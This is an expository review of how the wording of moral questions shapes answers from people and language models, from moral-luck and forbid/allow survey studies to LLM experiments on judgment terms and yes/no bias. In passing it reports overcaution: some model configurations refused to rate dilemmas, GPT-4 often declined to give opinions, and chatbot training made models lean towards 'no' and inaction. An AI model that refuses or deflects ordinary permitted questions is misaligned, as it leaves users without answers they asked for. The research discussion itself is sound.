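Philosophers call it "moral luck" when chance affects how people judge somebody. Kneer and Machery (2019) studied it in *No luck for moral luck* with a vignette about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the child drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. Some participants read one version, and others read both. All of them rated wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment on seven-point scales.

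The table gives the effect of the child's death as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Question | d, one version each | d, both versions | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | .44 | .16 | 89% |
| Blame | .39 | .24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | .26 | .06 | 96% |
| Punishment | .79 | .47 | 64% |

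The effects on permissibility were not statistically significant. Most people who saw both versions treated the two mothers alike on every measure, though the majority was smaller for punishment. The outcome therefore matters most when people see only one, as they normally do outside experiments.

Kneer and Machery repeated the study with a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead. Among people who read only one version, the deaths of three children had an effect of .36 on wrongness, .33 on blame and 1.07 on punishment. Punishment judgments again differed from the others. Blame judgments resembled wrongness judgments, which conflicts with Cushman's finding that they resemble punishment judgments.

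Differences in the questions could explain some of the conflict. Cushman asked how much blame Jenny deserved, without specifying for what. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy the mother was "for leaving her son alone". Their wording directs attention to leaving the room, which was the same in both versions, while Cushman's allows people to blame Jenny for the burn. However, the outcome still had a large effect on answers to Kneer and Machery's punishment question, which also specified "for leaving her son alone". Their participants also answered all four questions and might have tried to keep their answers about wrongness and blame consistent. Cushman stated what his agents believed, whereas carelessness is hard to separate from risk in the bath story. An experiment could test whether the wording of the blame question matters by varying only what the agent is to blame for.

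In both studies, outcomes affected judgments of punishment more than judgments of wrongness or permissibility. In *Mental states*, a review of this research, Kupfer (2026) likewise reports that people mainly consider mental states when they judge wrongness. Kupfer adds that outcomes can affect moral judgments indirectly, because people use outcomes to infer what the agent was thinking.

Kneer and Machery's results support one version of this idea. Participants who read that the child drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was fine. The first group was no more likely to think that the mother knew about the danger, but agreed more strongly that she should have known. Statistically, this difference accounted for part of the outcome's effect on judgments of wrongness and punishment in the bath story. So the outcome can affect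 answers to a wrongness question even when people are trying to judge only the decision.

These findings may also explain why O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of the adjective in the drunk-driver vignettes. If blame depends more on outcome than wrongness does, the pedestrian's death should have widened the gap between "blameworthy" and "wrong". But every participant read all three versions, one after another, and that kind of comparison led most of Kneer and Machery's participants to ignore the outcome.

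### Bad but permissible

Murray and colleagues argue that trolley dilemmas and stories about burnt hands are poorly suited to separating "wrong" from "permissible", because people seldom think the agent in them has a right to do harm. They instead chose everyday situations in which the agent clearly has a choice. For example, a plane passenger refuses to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together, and a man mows his own lawn early on a Sunday although he knows the noise will probably wake the neighbours. They compared each story with a version in which the agent acts generously.

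In their first experiment, 311 people used sliders from 0 to 100, with 50 as a neutral midpoint. On average, they rated the selfish acts at about 36 on the slider from bad to good, but at about 62 on the slider from impermissible to permissible. Unlike the small shifts between O'Hara's adjectives, this difference is large enough to change whether a study would report that people disapproved of the acts or accepted them.

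In Malle's scheme, "bad" is a broader term than "wrong", so this experiment alone doesn't show that people consider the acts wrong but permissible. Murray and colleagues ran further experiments, with 1,438 participants in all, and conclude that people do sometimes make that judgment. They also found that beliefs about whether the agent had a right to act that way predicted permissibility but not wrongness, while beliefs about the agent's character predicted wrongness but not permissibility. These are correlations between people's answers, which Murray and colleagues call preliminary evidence.

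Malle suggested that rating scales and stories about completed acts had hidden the difference between these terms. Murray and colleagues found the difference even though they used sliders and stories about choices that the agents had already made. Malle could still be right that these features reduce the difference, but they don't always remove it. If nearly every story describes an act that people consider either both wrong and impermissible or neither, the choice of stories matters at least as much as the choice of scale.

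### Judging an act and choosing it

A researcher can also replace the judgment term with a question about what the participant would do. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (Tassy, Oullier and colleagues, 2013) compared the two kinds of question and found that choices were more utilitarian than judgments overall. Some people said they would perform an act they had judged unacceptable. Judgments and choices agreed for dilemmas without a moral element, so the participants were not simply confused by having two questions.

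This gap is the reverse of the one in the 2006 study by Borg and colleagues, whose respondents were less likely to say they would do something like pushing the stranger than to say it was acceptable. Squeamishness can make a person refuse to do something she considers permissible, and concern for the people she could save may make her willing to do something she considers wrong. Which effect is more common probably depends on the dilemma, so a researcher cannot assume that "Would you do it?" will always get more "yes" answers than "Is it acceptable?", or always fewer.

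Answers to the two questions may also depend on different factors. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) asked 102 students "Is it acceptable to … in order to …?" and "Would you … in order to …?" about ten moral dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially a lack of emotional response, gave more utilitarian answers about what they would do, but the traits did not predict their answers about what was acceptable. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (2022), people chose to sacrifice someone more often when the proposed action was plausible, but plausibility did not significantly affect their moral judgments. Both studies found a significant effect on one answer and a non-significant effect on the other, which is weaker evidence that the effects differ than a direct test of the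 difference.

*Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) reports laboratory trolley problems with economic incentives and real consequences for the people involved, designed to observe decisions and not only predictions. Many people judge that harming one person to save several is permissible in some cases but not in others, depending on how the harm comes about. In the laboratory, such differences in moral judgment did not lead to different decisions. Gold and colleagues conclude that people can have reasons for acting besides the morality of the act. Asking people what they would choose may therefore be useful for studying behaviour, but it cannot replace asking them what is permissible or wrong.

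### Which differences are level shifts

Adding a constant to the ratings is enough to correct a level shift. The differences between O'Hara's four adjectives are the closest to a level shift in these experiments. Adding 0.36 points to the average "blameworthy" rating gives the average for "wrong", but this correction would be unreliable for stories that vary the outcome.

No constant can convert Cushman's blame ratings into wrongness ratings, because the correction would have to raise the ratings for failed attempts and lower those for accidents. The conversion from "permissible" to "wrong" also depends on the story, because a person's right to do something may make it permissible without making it good. The evidence that the law affects judgments of "impermissible" more than judgments of "wrong" is weaker, because Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found this difference in only one of their two analyses.

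The harsher answers to "should" are more difficult to classify. They would look like a level shift if people considered every act in the study equally optional. But few people think a passer-by is free to ignore a drowning child, while many think a passenger is free to keep his seat. Across such a range of stories, the gap between "should" and "permissible" would vary between acts.

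## Changing the judgment term in prompts to language models

When researchers replace one moral term in a prompt with another, a language model might give the same answer every time, as if "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were synonyms. It might answer each question according to the term's meaning, like a person who thinks Dana may throw the switch but denies that she should. Or its answer might depend mostly on the words that appeared around the term in its training text, and little on the story. Few experiments can distinguish these possibilities, because few change only the term.

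### Acceptable, right and should

Huang's preprint, best known for its yes/no questions, also contains a large experiment with rating scales. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families rated 20 dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others, redistribution, assisted dying and similar subjects. Huang ran most models with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. Some configurations refused to rate two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

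The story stayed the same while the question varied. It used "acceptable", "right" or "should", the scale ran from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, and the favourable end was either the highest number or the lowest. One of the 12 resulting forms began "How morally acceptable is it to", with 0 for totally unacceptable and 10 for totally acceptable. In every form, the models rated each of the two courses of action in a separate request. Huang converted the ratings to a number a between 0 (least favourable) and 1 (most favourable) and calculated a stance:

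stance = a(course with the better consequences) − a(course that follows a moral rule)

If a model rates throwing the switch at 8 out of 10 and leaving it alone at 5, its stance is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Huang then worked out how much of the variance between forms went with each part of the question:

| Part of the question form | Share of the variance between forms |
|---|---|
| Judgment term | 44.6% |
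| Judgment term combined with scale direction | 25.3% |
| Scale direction | 19.9% |
| Numeric range (0–10 or 0–100) | 2–3% |

The second row shows how much the effect of the term depends on which way the scale runs. Suppose "should" gives a stance 0.2 higher than "acceptable" when 10 is the favourable end, and 0.2 lower when 0 is. The two terms would give the same stance when averaged over both directions, so the first row would show no effect of the term. All of the difference would appear in the second row.

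The term therefore mattered more than anything else about the form, but the form had little effect overall. A model's stances on the 18 dilemmas typically covered most of the range from −1 to 1, with the highest 1.35 to 1.98 above the lowest, while the spread between forms was only 0.10 to 0.21. This comparison makes the effect of form look a little smaller than it was, because the first figure is a range and the second is something like a standard deviation. Share of variance is a fairer measure, and differences between dilemmas accounted for 79% to 97% of it. If the term's share of the remainder were the same in every configuration, the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" would account for roughly 1% to 9% of the total variance.

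Even a small effect can reverse a verdict if the model is nearly undecided. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off, the spread between forms was larger than the stance on three of the 18 dilemmas. On one of them the stance was +0.04 and the spread was 0.15, so a researcher who used a single form could easily have found the model on either side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also found that unstable verdicts were concentrated in borderline cases, though that study changed the narration and the structure of the prompt.

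Some differences between models are much too large for the judgment term to explain. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, while the average for the other leading models was −0.67. Huang read some of its replies and found that it gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, so it hadn't misread the scale.

The form can have a larger effect in other models, however. Huang also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model that anyone can download. Differences between dilemmas accounted for only 42% of the variance in its stances without extended reasoning, compared with 86% with it.

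### Is the effect of the term an error?

Huang describes the 12 forms as logically equivalent and counts any disagreement between them as incoherence. That is reasonable for the direction and range of the scale, since a model's stance should not depend on which end is favourable. It is also reasonable for the combined effect of term and direction, because any difference in meaning between "should" and "acceptable" stays the same size when the scale is reversed. Scale direction and the combined effect make up about 45% of the variance between forms, and that part is very likely measurement error.

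The 44.6% that goes with the term alone may partly reflect sensible answers to different questions. For example, a model might treat both of Dana's options as permissible but throwing the switch as better. Asked what is acceptable, it could rate throwing the switch at 0.9 and leaving it at 0.7, a stance of 0.2. Asked what she should do, it could rate them at 0.8 and 0.2, a stance of 0.6. Both pairs of ratings are sensible, but Huang's measure would record the 0.4 change in stance as incoherence.

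Researchers often use these terms interchangeably. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), for example, uses all three of Huang's terms for one judgment. It asks models "Is it right to report?" and describes this as a test of whether reporting is morally acceptable, "i.e., what the observer should do".

The variance shares can't show whether models draw the distinction, because they have no sign and Huang doesn't report which term produced the more favourable ratings. The stance is a difference between two ratings, so it can't detect a uniform shift like the one O'Hara and colleagues found for people. If "should" lowered the ratings of both courses by 0.2, the stance would stay the same.

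Adding the two ratings would be more informative than subtracting them. Both courses can be fully acceptable, so the sum can approach 2 for "acceptable". Dana can't both throw the switch and leave it alone, so the sum for "should" ought to stay near 1 or below. If a model's sums were high for "acceptable" and close to 1 for "should", especially in dilemmas where people consider both courses permissible, that would be good evidence that the model was answering two different questions. Huang's data package includes the text of every reply, so checking this would not require a new experiment.

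A second check, using new prompts, would be to replace "should" with "ought to", which means nearly the same, and compare the effect with that of replacing "should" with "acceptable". If the near-synonym changed the model's stance just as much, the model would probably be reacting to the words rather than their meanings. Giving people the same 12 forms would also help. Huang reports human results for these dilemmas, but they are choice rates from an earlier study, so they don't show how much people's ratings depend on the term.

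### When "must" appears in the story

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether words of obligation lead models to report obligations where people don't. They added these words to the vignette and kept the judgment term in the question fixed, so the experiment is more about surface cues than about synonyms.

One set of sentences described everyday behaviour, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run." A second set described people doing their jobs or looking after their families, for example a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. Park and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to write versions of each sentence with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They then asked other models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expressed an obligation, and had them answer 1 or 0. For the everyday sentences,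 the models answered 1 this often:

| Model | No word of obligation | With the word | With the word negated ("must not") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2% | 88% | 92% |

The effect is very large, although the abstract's figure of over 90% holds for only two of these six models. The effect varied somewhat by word. Averaged over the models, the share was 86% for "must", 83% for "ought to", 79% for "should" and 64% for "have to". The gap between "must" and "should" is surprisingly small, given that people often use "should" only to give advice. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

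The answers may not be mistakes. "I must put extra protein powder in her shake" expresses an obligation, even if the speaker has no such obligation. A linguist asked whether the sentence is deontic might well say yes. The results for the negated sentences have the same problem, because "I must not" expresses an obligation to refrain.

The sentences about jobs and families support this reading. GPT-4o classed 99% of them as deontic when they included a word of obligation but only 6% when they didn't, although many of those without one describe things the person is plainly supposed to do. A model that took the question to be about grammar would probably answer this way. A clearer test would ask whether the speaker has an obligation to do what the sentence describes.

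Park and colleagues also asked 100 university-educated people to rate pairs of sentences, with and without "must", on the question "Does the context of the sentence imply an obligation?" For everyday sentences, adding "must" raised the mean human rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. For the job and family sentences, it raised the human mean from 3.11 to 4.17 and GPT-4o's from 0.30 to 4.95.

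GPT-4o seems to have relied on the word more than people did. Its average changed by 4.8 points, compared with 1.43 for people. The model's question was worded differently, and its scale was apparently different too. The paper describes the human scale as running from 1 to 5 in one place and from 0 to 5 in another, and GPT-4o can't have averaged 0.10 on a scale that starts at 1. But the difference in scales can't explain such a large gap between the two changes.

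But people relied on it too. Their mean for the everyday sentences crossed the midpoint on both scales. Park and colleagues define the bias as seeing an obligation where people see none, but on average these participants leaned towards seeing one. Their answers also varied much more than GPT-4o's, so an average of 3.33 probably combines answers from people who thought the word settled the question and people who didn't.

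Two further experiments show that the word doesn't always determine the answer. In one, Park and colleagues kept the sentences the same and changed the question, which is closer to changing the judgment term. They replaced "deontic" with "an obligation" and then with "mandates compliance in all cases". The last version is much stricter, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Exaone-8B classed almost none of the everyday sentences that way, with or without "must". These models evidently treated it as a different question. Other models still gave more positive answers when "must" was present.

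In the other experiment, the story included a reason not to comply. For example, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday but has to leave town that morning for a family emergency. Across 110 such cases, adding words of obligation made little difference to whether models answered that the person still had to keep the commitment, and the small differences went in both directions. Perhaps these words matter most when a short sentence gives no other information. In some of the models, their effect on everyday sentences also shrank as the prompt got longer.

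The proposed remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt and ask the model to explain its reasoning. The examples included "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" as an obligation and "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" as a non-obligation. With two examples of each kind, the average share of everyday sentences that models classed as obligations fell from 88% to 41%, and adding the request for reasoning lowered it to 28%. The share of job and family sentences classed as obligations stayed at about 95%.

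This shows that the models could apply the intended distinction once someone had explained it. They may not have misjudged the original question, because the examples also clarified what it meant. Something other than the word must also have had a considerable effect on the answers. Before the researchers added examples, GPT-4o classed 62% of the everyday sentences as obligations, compared with 98% in the main experiment, while Llama-3.1-8B classed 90%, compared with 54%.

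### Other small changes of wording

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, had earlier tested models in Chinese, using words for bad behaviour, such as loud shouting, and no vignette. They asked whether each behaviour was moral and then whether its negation was. The two answers were consistent for 84% of words with GPT-3.5, 68% with Gemini Pro, 58% with ChatGLM2 and 53% with Ernie. These models are now obsolete, and the measure has a weakness that would affect newer ones too, because someone who thinks loud shouting is immoral could consistently think that keeping quiet is neither moral nor immoral.

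Older models could also react too little to a change of wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment in which small edits changed what an act meant. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about the same. The models included GPT-4o-mini, which Park and colleagues found to be extremely sensitive to "must". The paper suggests that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. That would explain the prisoner result, since the two sentences differ by only one word, but it doesn't obviously predict such a large effect of "must". A simpler explanation is that "must" is a strong clue to the answer when the question is about obligation, while "rightfully" matters only to a reader who thinks through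 what the campaign would do.

### Wrong, permissible and blameworthy

The most direct test would give language models and people the same vignette and change only the judgment term, using words such as "wrong", "permissible", "acceptable" and "blameworthy". Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no experiment that does all of this. The searches didn't cover psychology journals or the wider web, so such experiments may well exist.

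*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) varied both the judgment term and what was judged. People and models read about patients who might receive a kidney, including one who had engaged in a harmful behaviour. They gave similar ratings of whether that patient was responsible for the behaviour, and both gave lower ratings if the patient had stopped after the diagnosis. But models agreed much less than people did that the patient was at fault for being deprived of a kidney.

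The paper suggests that models accept the causal claim but resist the step from it to blame. But the fault question came with a different set of vignettes, and it was about losing the kidney rather than the behaviour. A patient can be responsible for what he did without being at fault for someone else's decision about the kidney. People faced the same change of question, so the change doesn't explain why models and people agreed on one question but not the other. It does mean we can't attribute the difference to the word "fault".

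Some evidence also suggests that models merge questions that people keep separate. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and models gave reasons for their judgments, including those about whether an excuse released someone from a duty. Suppose a babysitter says she needn't watch the children because it's Tuesday. One can object that the day of the week is irrelevant, or that leaving children alone is morally wrong. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the most capable models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The paper concludes that models tend to respond to how morally charged the whole scenario is.

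If that tendency is general, a model could give similar answers for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" because it rates how bad the situation sounds each time. Varying the outcome, as Cushman did, would test this better than comparing average ratings. If a model treats the terms as synonyms, an accidental burn should raise its ratings of wrongness as much as its ratings of blame. In people, it mainly raises blame.

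## Forbidding and not allowing in opinion surveys

The oldest documented case of logically equivalent questions getting different answers comes from opinion polling. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment on two comparable samples of Americans. One sample answered "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?" The other answered the same question with "allow" in place of "forbid".

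| Question | Against the speeches | In favour | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the United States forbid them? | 46% (yes) | 39% (no) | 15% |
| Should the United States allow them? | 62% (no) | 21% (yes) | 17% |

The two figures in the second column differ by 16 percentage points, or by 21 points (54% versus 75%) among people who gave an opinion. They should match if forbidding is the same as not allowing.

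Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches, but they were still more willing to "not allow" them than to "forbid" them. Schuman and Presser also tried the two verbs on other subjects, such as X-rated films. In later replications by other researchers, the size and even the direction of the difference varied with the question, the sample and the survey method. Bregje Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, found that, overall, people are more willing to answer "no, don't forbid it" than "yes, allow it".

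### Why the answers differ

According to the meta-analysis, the usual explanation is that "forbid" has extreme connotations. It may also refer to a stronger act than "not allow". To forbid speeches, a government would have to pass a law and enforce it, but it could "not allow" them just by refusing a permit for the hall. Respondents who understood the verbs this way would treat the two wordings as different questions.

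Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, instead attributed the difference to indifferent respondents. Someone who doesn't care about the speeches may not want to endorse either the speeches or a ban on them, and so answers "no" whichever question she is asked. The pollster then counts her as tolerant if the question used "forbid" and intolerant if it used "allow". Hippler and Schwarz supported this explanation with four experiments on a total of 1,008 German adults.

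Holleman asked whether the difference arises when respondents work out what they think or when they then decide whether "yes" or "no" fits it better. Respondents may think of censorship when they read "forbid" and of subversion when they read "allow", and so consult different attitudes. Or they may consult the same attitude but need it to be stronger to say "yes, forbid" than to say "no, do not allow".

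Percentages alone can't settle this, so Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, used correlations in two experiments, one about environmental issues and one about ethnic groups. If the verbs tapped different attitudes, answers to two "forbid" questions should go together more closely than answers to a "forbid" question and an "allow" question, after allowing for random error. The results showed that the two kinds of question are congeneric, which means that they measure the same attitude but may express it differently on the answer scale. In symbols, with the "allow" answers reversed so that high numbers always mean opposition:

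forbid answer = a₁ + b₁T + error

allow answer = a₂ + b₂T + error

T is the same attitude in both lines. The constants a and b can differ between them, and a lower a₁ would make the "forbid" answers look more tolerant.

This is good evidence against the idea that the verbs call up different attitudes. The connotations of "forbid" could still matter, because a harsh-sounding verb could make people need a stronger attitude before they say yes. In a later article, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman concluded that the two questions are equally valid measures and that people translate similar attitudes into different answers.

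The pattern also appears in questions that don't involve bans. In *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) had people rate how readable texts were, and the ratings were more favourable when the questions used negative wording. A reader may deny that a text is difficult without being willing to call it easy. A difference in thresholds can explain this result, but the strength of a government ban can't.

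Thresholds are harder to separate from indifference, because people without strong views are likely to fall between the two thresholds. Response times might help, since people whose views lie close to a threshold should take longer to answer. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, analysed response times together with answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions about medical and ethical issues. These issues are closer to the subjects of moral vignettes than the speeches Rugg asked about.

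### One hundred people with the same views

Suppose 100 people are scored from 1 to 100 on how strongly they oppose the speeches, with one person at each score. Everyone who scores above 25 answers "no, do not allow", but only those who score above 46 answer "yes, forbid".

| Opposition score | People | Should the government allow the speeches? | Should it forbid them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 25 | Yes | No |
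| 26–46 | 21 | No | No |
| 47–100 | 54 | No | Yes |

The "allow" question yields 75 opponents and the "forbid" question yields 54, although each person's attitude is the same under both. These numbers match the percentages from Rugg's poll with the "no opinion" answers left out, but this is not evidence for the explanation, because we chose the thresholds to produce the match.

A researcher who gave both questions to all 100 people would record a flip rate of 21%. Cohen's kappa would be only 0.56, since the observed agreement is 0.79 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.52. Low agreement between two question forms therefore doesn't show that respondents' views are unstable.

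The gap depends on how many people score between the two thresholds. On a polarised issue, 25 people might score 25 or lower, five between 26 and 46, and the other 70 above 46. The same thresholds would then give 75 opponents under "allow" and 70 under "forbid". This could explain why the size of the asymmetry varies so much between topics. It doesn't explain the reversals in direction, unless the thresholds also changed places or the reversals were due to chance.

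The 21 people in the middle could be indifferent, as Hippler and Schwarz propose, or they could mildly oppose the speeches but also oppose a ban. Both explanations fit the same percentages, but a follow-up question about how much these people care would help to tell which is right.

### Acquiescence pushes the other way

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts, is easy to confuse with the forbid/allow asymmetry because both can make someone give the same answer to opposite questions. An acquiescent respondent says "yes" both to forbidding something and to allowing it, whereas the asymmetry comes from people who say "no" to both.

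Suppose that 60 people out of 100 oppose the speeches and 40 favour them, with no difference in thresholds. Ten of the 100, six opponents and four supporters, say "yes" to either question. The "forbid" question gets 64 yeses, because the four supporters join the 60 opponents. The "allow" question gets 54 noes, because the six opponents say "yes". Acquiescence alone would make people look readier to forbid than to not allow, the reverse of what Rugg found. If some of Rugg's respondents were acquiescent, the effect of the verbs was larger than the gap in his percentages.

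### The same kind of test on language models

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 40 pairs of allow/forbid questions. They adapted the questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a survey of US adults, and sampled 50 answers to each version at temperature 1. A positive score in the table means that a model's answers changed in the same direction as people's do. The scores are apparently percentage points, since a count of 50 answers can't change by 60.

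| Model | Score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7b | −60.4 | Yes |
| Llama2 13b | −55.1 | Yes |
| Llama2 70b | −42.2 | Yes |
| Llama2 7b-chat | −7.1 | No |
| Llama2 13b-chat | −7.3 | No |
| Llama2 70b-chat | +4.0 | No |
| Solar | +6.8 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | +8.6 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +25.3 | Yes |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers changed significantly in the same direction as people's. The three Llama2 models with large negative scores are base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Llama2 7b needed nearly 7,000 attempts, on average, to produce 50 usable answers, so its score is based on a tiny and possibly unusual part of its output. Tjuatja and colleagues also tried GPT-4 but left it out because it often declined to give an opinion.

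The similarity between GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25 points and Rugg's 21 means little, because no people answered the same 40 pairs, and Tjuatja and colleagues compared the directions of effects, not their sizes. The model also reacted to changes that people can usually ignore. When the researchers scrambled the middle letters of words in the same questions, its score was −23.2, almost as large in magnitude as the effect of the verbs.

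The wording of the questions raises a further doubt. The score is the share of answers that chose option B in the original version minus the share that chose option A in the modified one. On Rugg's questions, with "yes" as A and "no" as B, this would correctly compare "no, do not allow" with "yes, forbid". But the one pair printed in the paper changes far more than the verb. The original asks whether voting is a privilege that "can be limited", and the modified version asks whether it is a fundamental right that "should not be forbidden in any way". A model that consistently answers in favor of the right to vote would choose "no" and then "yes", and would correctly score zero. A model that answers against the limits in the first question, but also against the sweeping "in any way" in the second, would choose "no" twice. Its score would look human-like for a reason unrelated to "forbid" and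 "allow". If many of the other 39 pairs are similar, the scores partly reflect these other wording changes. This would be easy to check because the dataset is public.

All nine models are now obsolete, and the follow-ups tested related effects instead of repeating the forbid/allow comparison. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun objected that Tjuatja and colleagues had tested acquiescence with questions beginning "Wouldn't you agree", because the negative "wouldn't" can itself influence people's answers. Braun used 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. People tend to agree, by an estimated 10% or so, but the models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), however, found that some models strongly favour "yes" and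 others "no".

A model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would reproduce the human pattern on Rugg's questions, even if it had no threshold for forbidding or allowing. It would answer "no" when asked whether to forbid the speeches and also when asked whether to allow them.

A model could also answer "no" to both of Rugg's questions because it tends to choose the last option, which is usually "no" in a yes/no question. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey that includes questions about which acts are morally justifiable. They made ten kinds of change to the questions and answer options, though none swapped "forbid" for "allow". Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it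 came first, with increases ranging from 5% to more than 2,000%.

Two preprints from January 2026 come closer to moral judgment by using "should" and "should not" instead of "allow" and "forbid". In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed with negated statements, such as "They should NOT rob the store", 80% of the time. The paper counts this as endorsing the act and suggests that the models failed to process "not". But judging from the increases it reports, the same models seem to have agreed with the plain "should" statements only about 29% of the time, so they mostly rejected both versions.

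Rejecting both statements can be consistent if the act is optional. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which uses the same pair, therefore treats its measure as an upper bound on endorsement. Few people would call robbing a store optional, though, so at least some of these answers probably come from overlooking the word "not" or from a tendency to disagree.

Statements about plainly good acts could show whether a model overlooks "not" or favours disagreement. A model that overlooks "not" would agree with both "They should help the injured child" and "They should not help the injured child". A model that favours disagreement would correctly disagree with the second statement, but might also disagree with the first.

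## Yes and no answers from language models

Researchers can avoid the difficulty with "not" by naming the other course of action instead. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both means rejecting both leaving and staying.

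### The same course as "yes" and as "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) uses rewordings of this kind to compare language models with people. Some prompts asked the model for advice, and others asked it to imitate a person making the decision. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Newer models have since replaced all four.

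The first study compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, in which the option with the better consequences conflicts with a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than people did.

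The second study used the rewordings and had 474 new participants. In one version of a question, "yes" endorsed a course of action, and in the other, "no" endorsed it. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both, so the course they recommended depended on the wording. The wording also influenced people somewhat, but much less, and they did not lean towards "no" overall. In a preprint, Cheung and colleagues gave the sample as 490 and named GPT-4o as the only model without the bias.

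A third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The models again leaned towards both "no" and inaction, while people leaned towards neither. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to dramatic, historical dilemmas.

### Answering "no" and doing nothing

A preference for inaction and a preference for the word "no" are easy to confuse, because most moral questions ask whether to do something. If a model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call, it could have either preference. The second question separates them:

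| Leave the call? | Stay on the call? | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model favours staying |
| Yes | No | The model favours leaving |
| No | No | The model tends to answer "no" |
| Yes | Yes | The model tends to answer "yes" |

A model can prefer both answering "no" and one of the options. Suppose it answers "no" 90% of the time when asked whether to leave and 60% of the time when asked whether to stay. It then favours staying in 90% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second. The average, 65%, suggests a moderate preference for staying, and the 50-percentage-point difference comes from the wording.

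Inaction can also be mistaken for obedience to a rule. In the trolley dilemma, leaving the switch alone is both the passive choice and the one that follows the rule against killing. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a rule, so respect for rules can't fully explain this preference.

When a study asks about each dilemma in only one form, its results can have several explanations. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests for advice about two dilemmas to each of two OpenAI models. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever in the trolley dilemma in 41.5% of its replies, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, did so in 99.2%. GPT-4o never recommended pushing the man off the footbridge, while o1-mini did so in 40.1% of its replies. In both dilemmas, "yes" meant acting, and acting saved more people. The reasoning model may have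 had more utilitarian views, but it may also have been less reluctant to act or more inclined to answer "yes". Its footbridge replies show that it didn't always answer "yes", but a moderate tendency to do so could still explain part of the gap between the models.

### Chatbot training as a cause

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The pretrained version had learned only to predict text. Meta had trained another version further as a chatbot, and another research group had trained a version called Centaur on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot leaned strongly towards "no" and inaction, while the other two did not.

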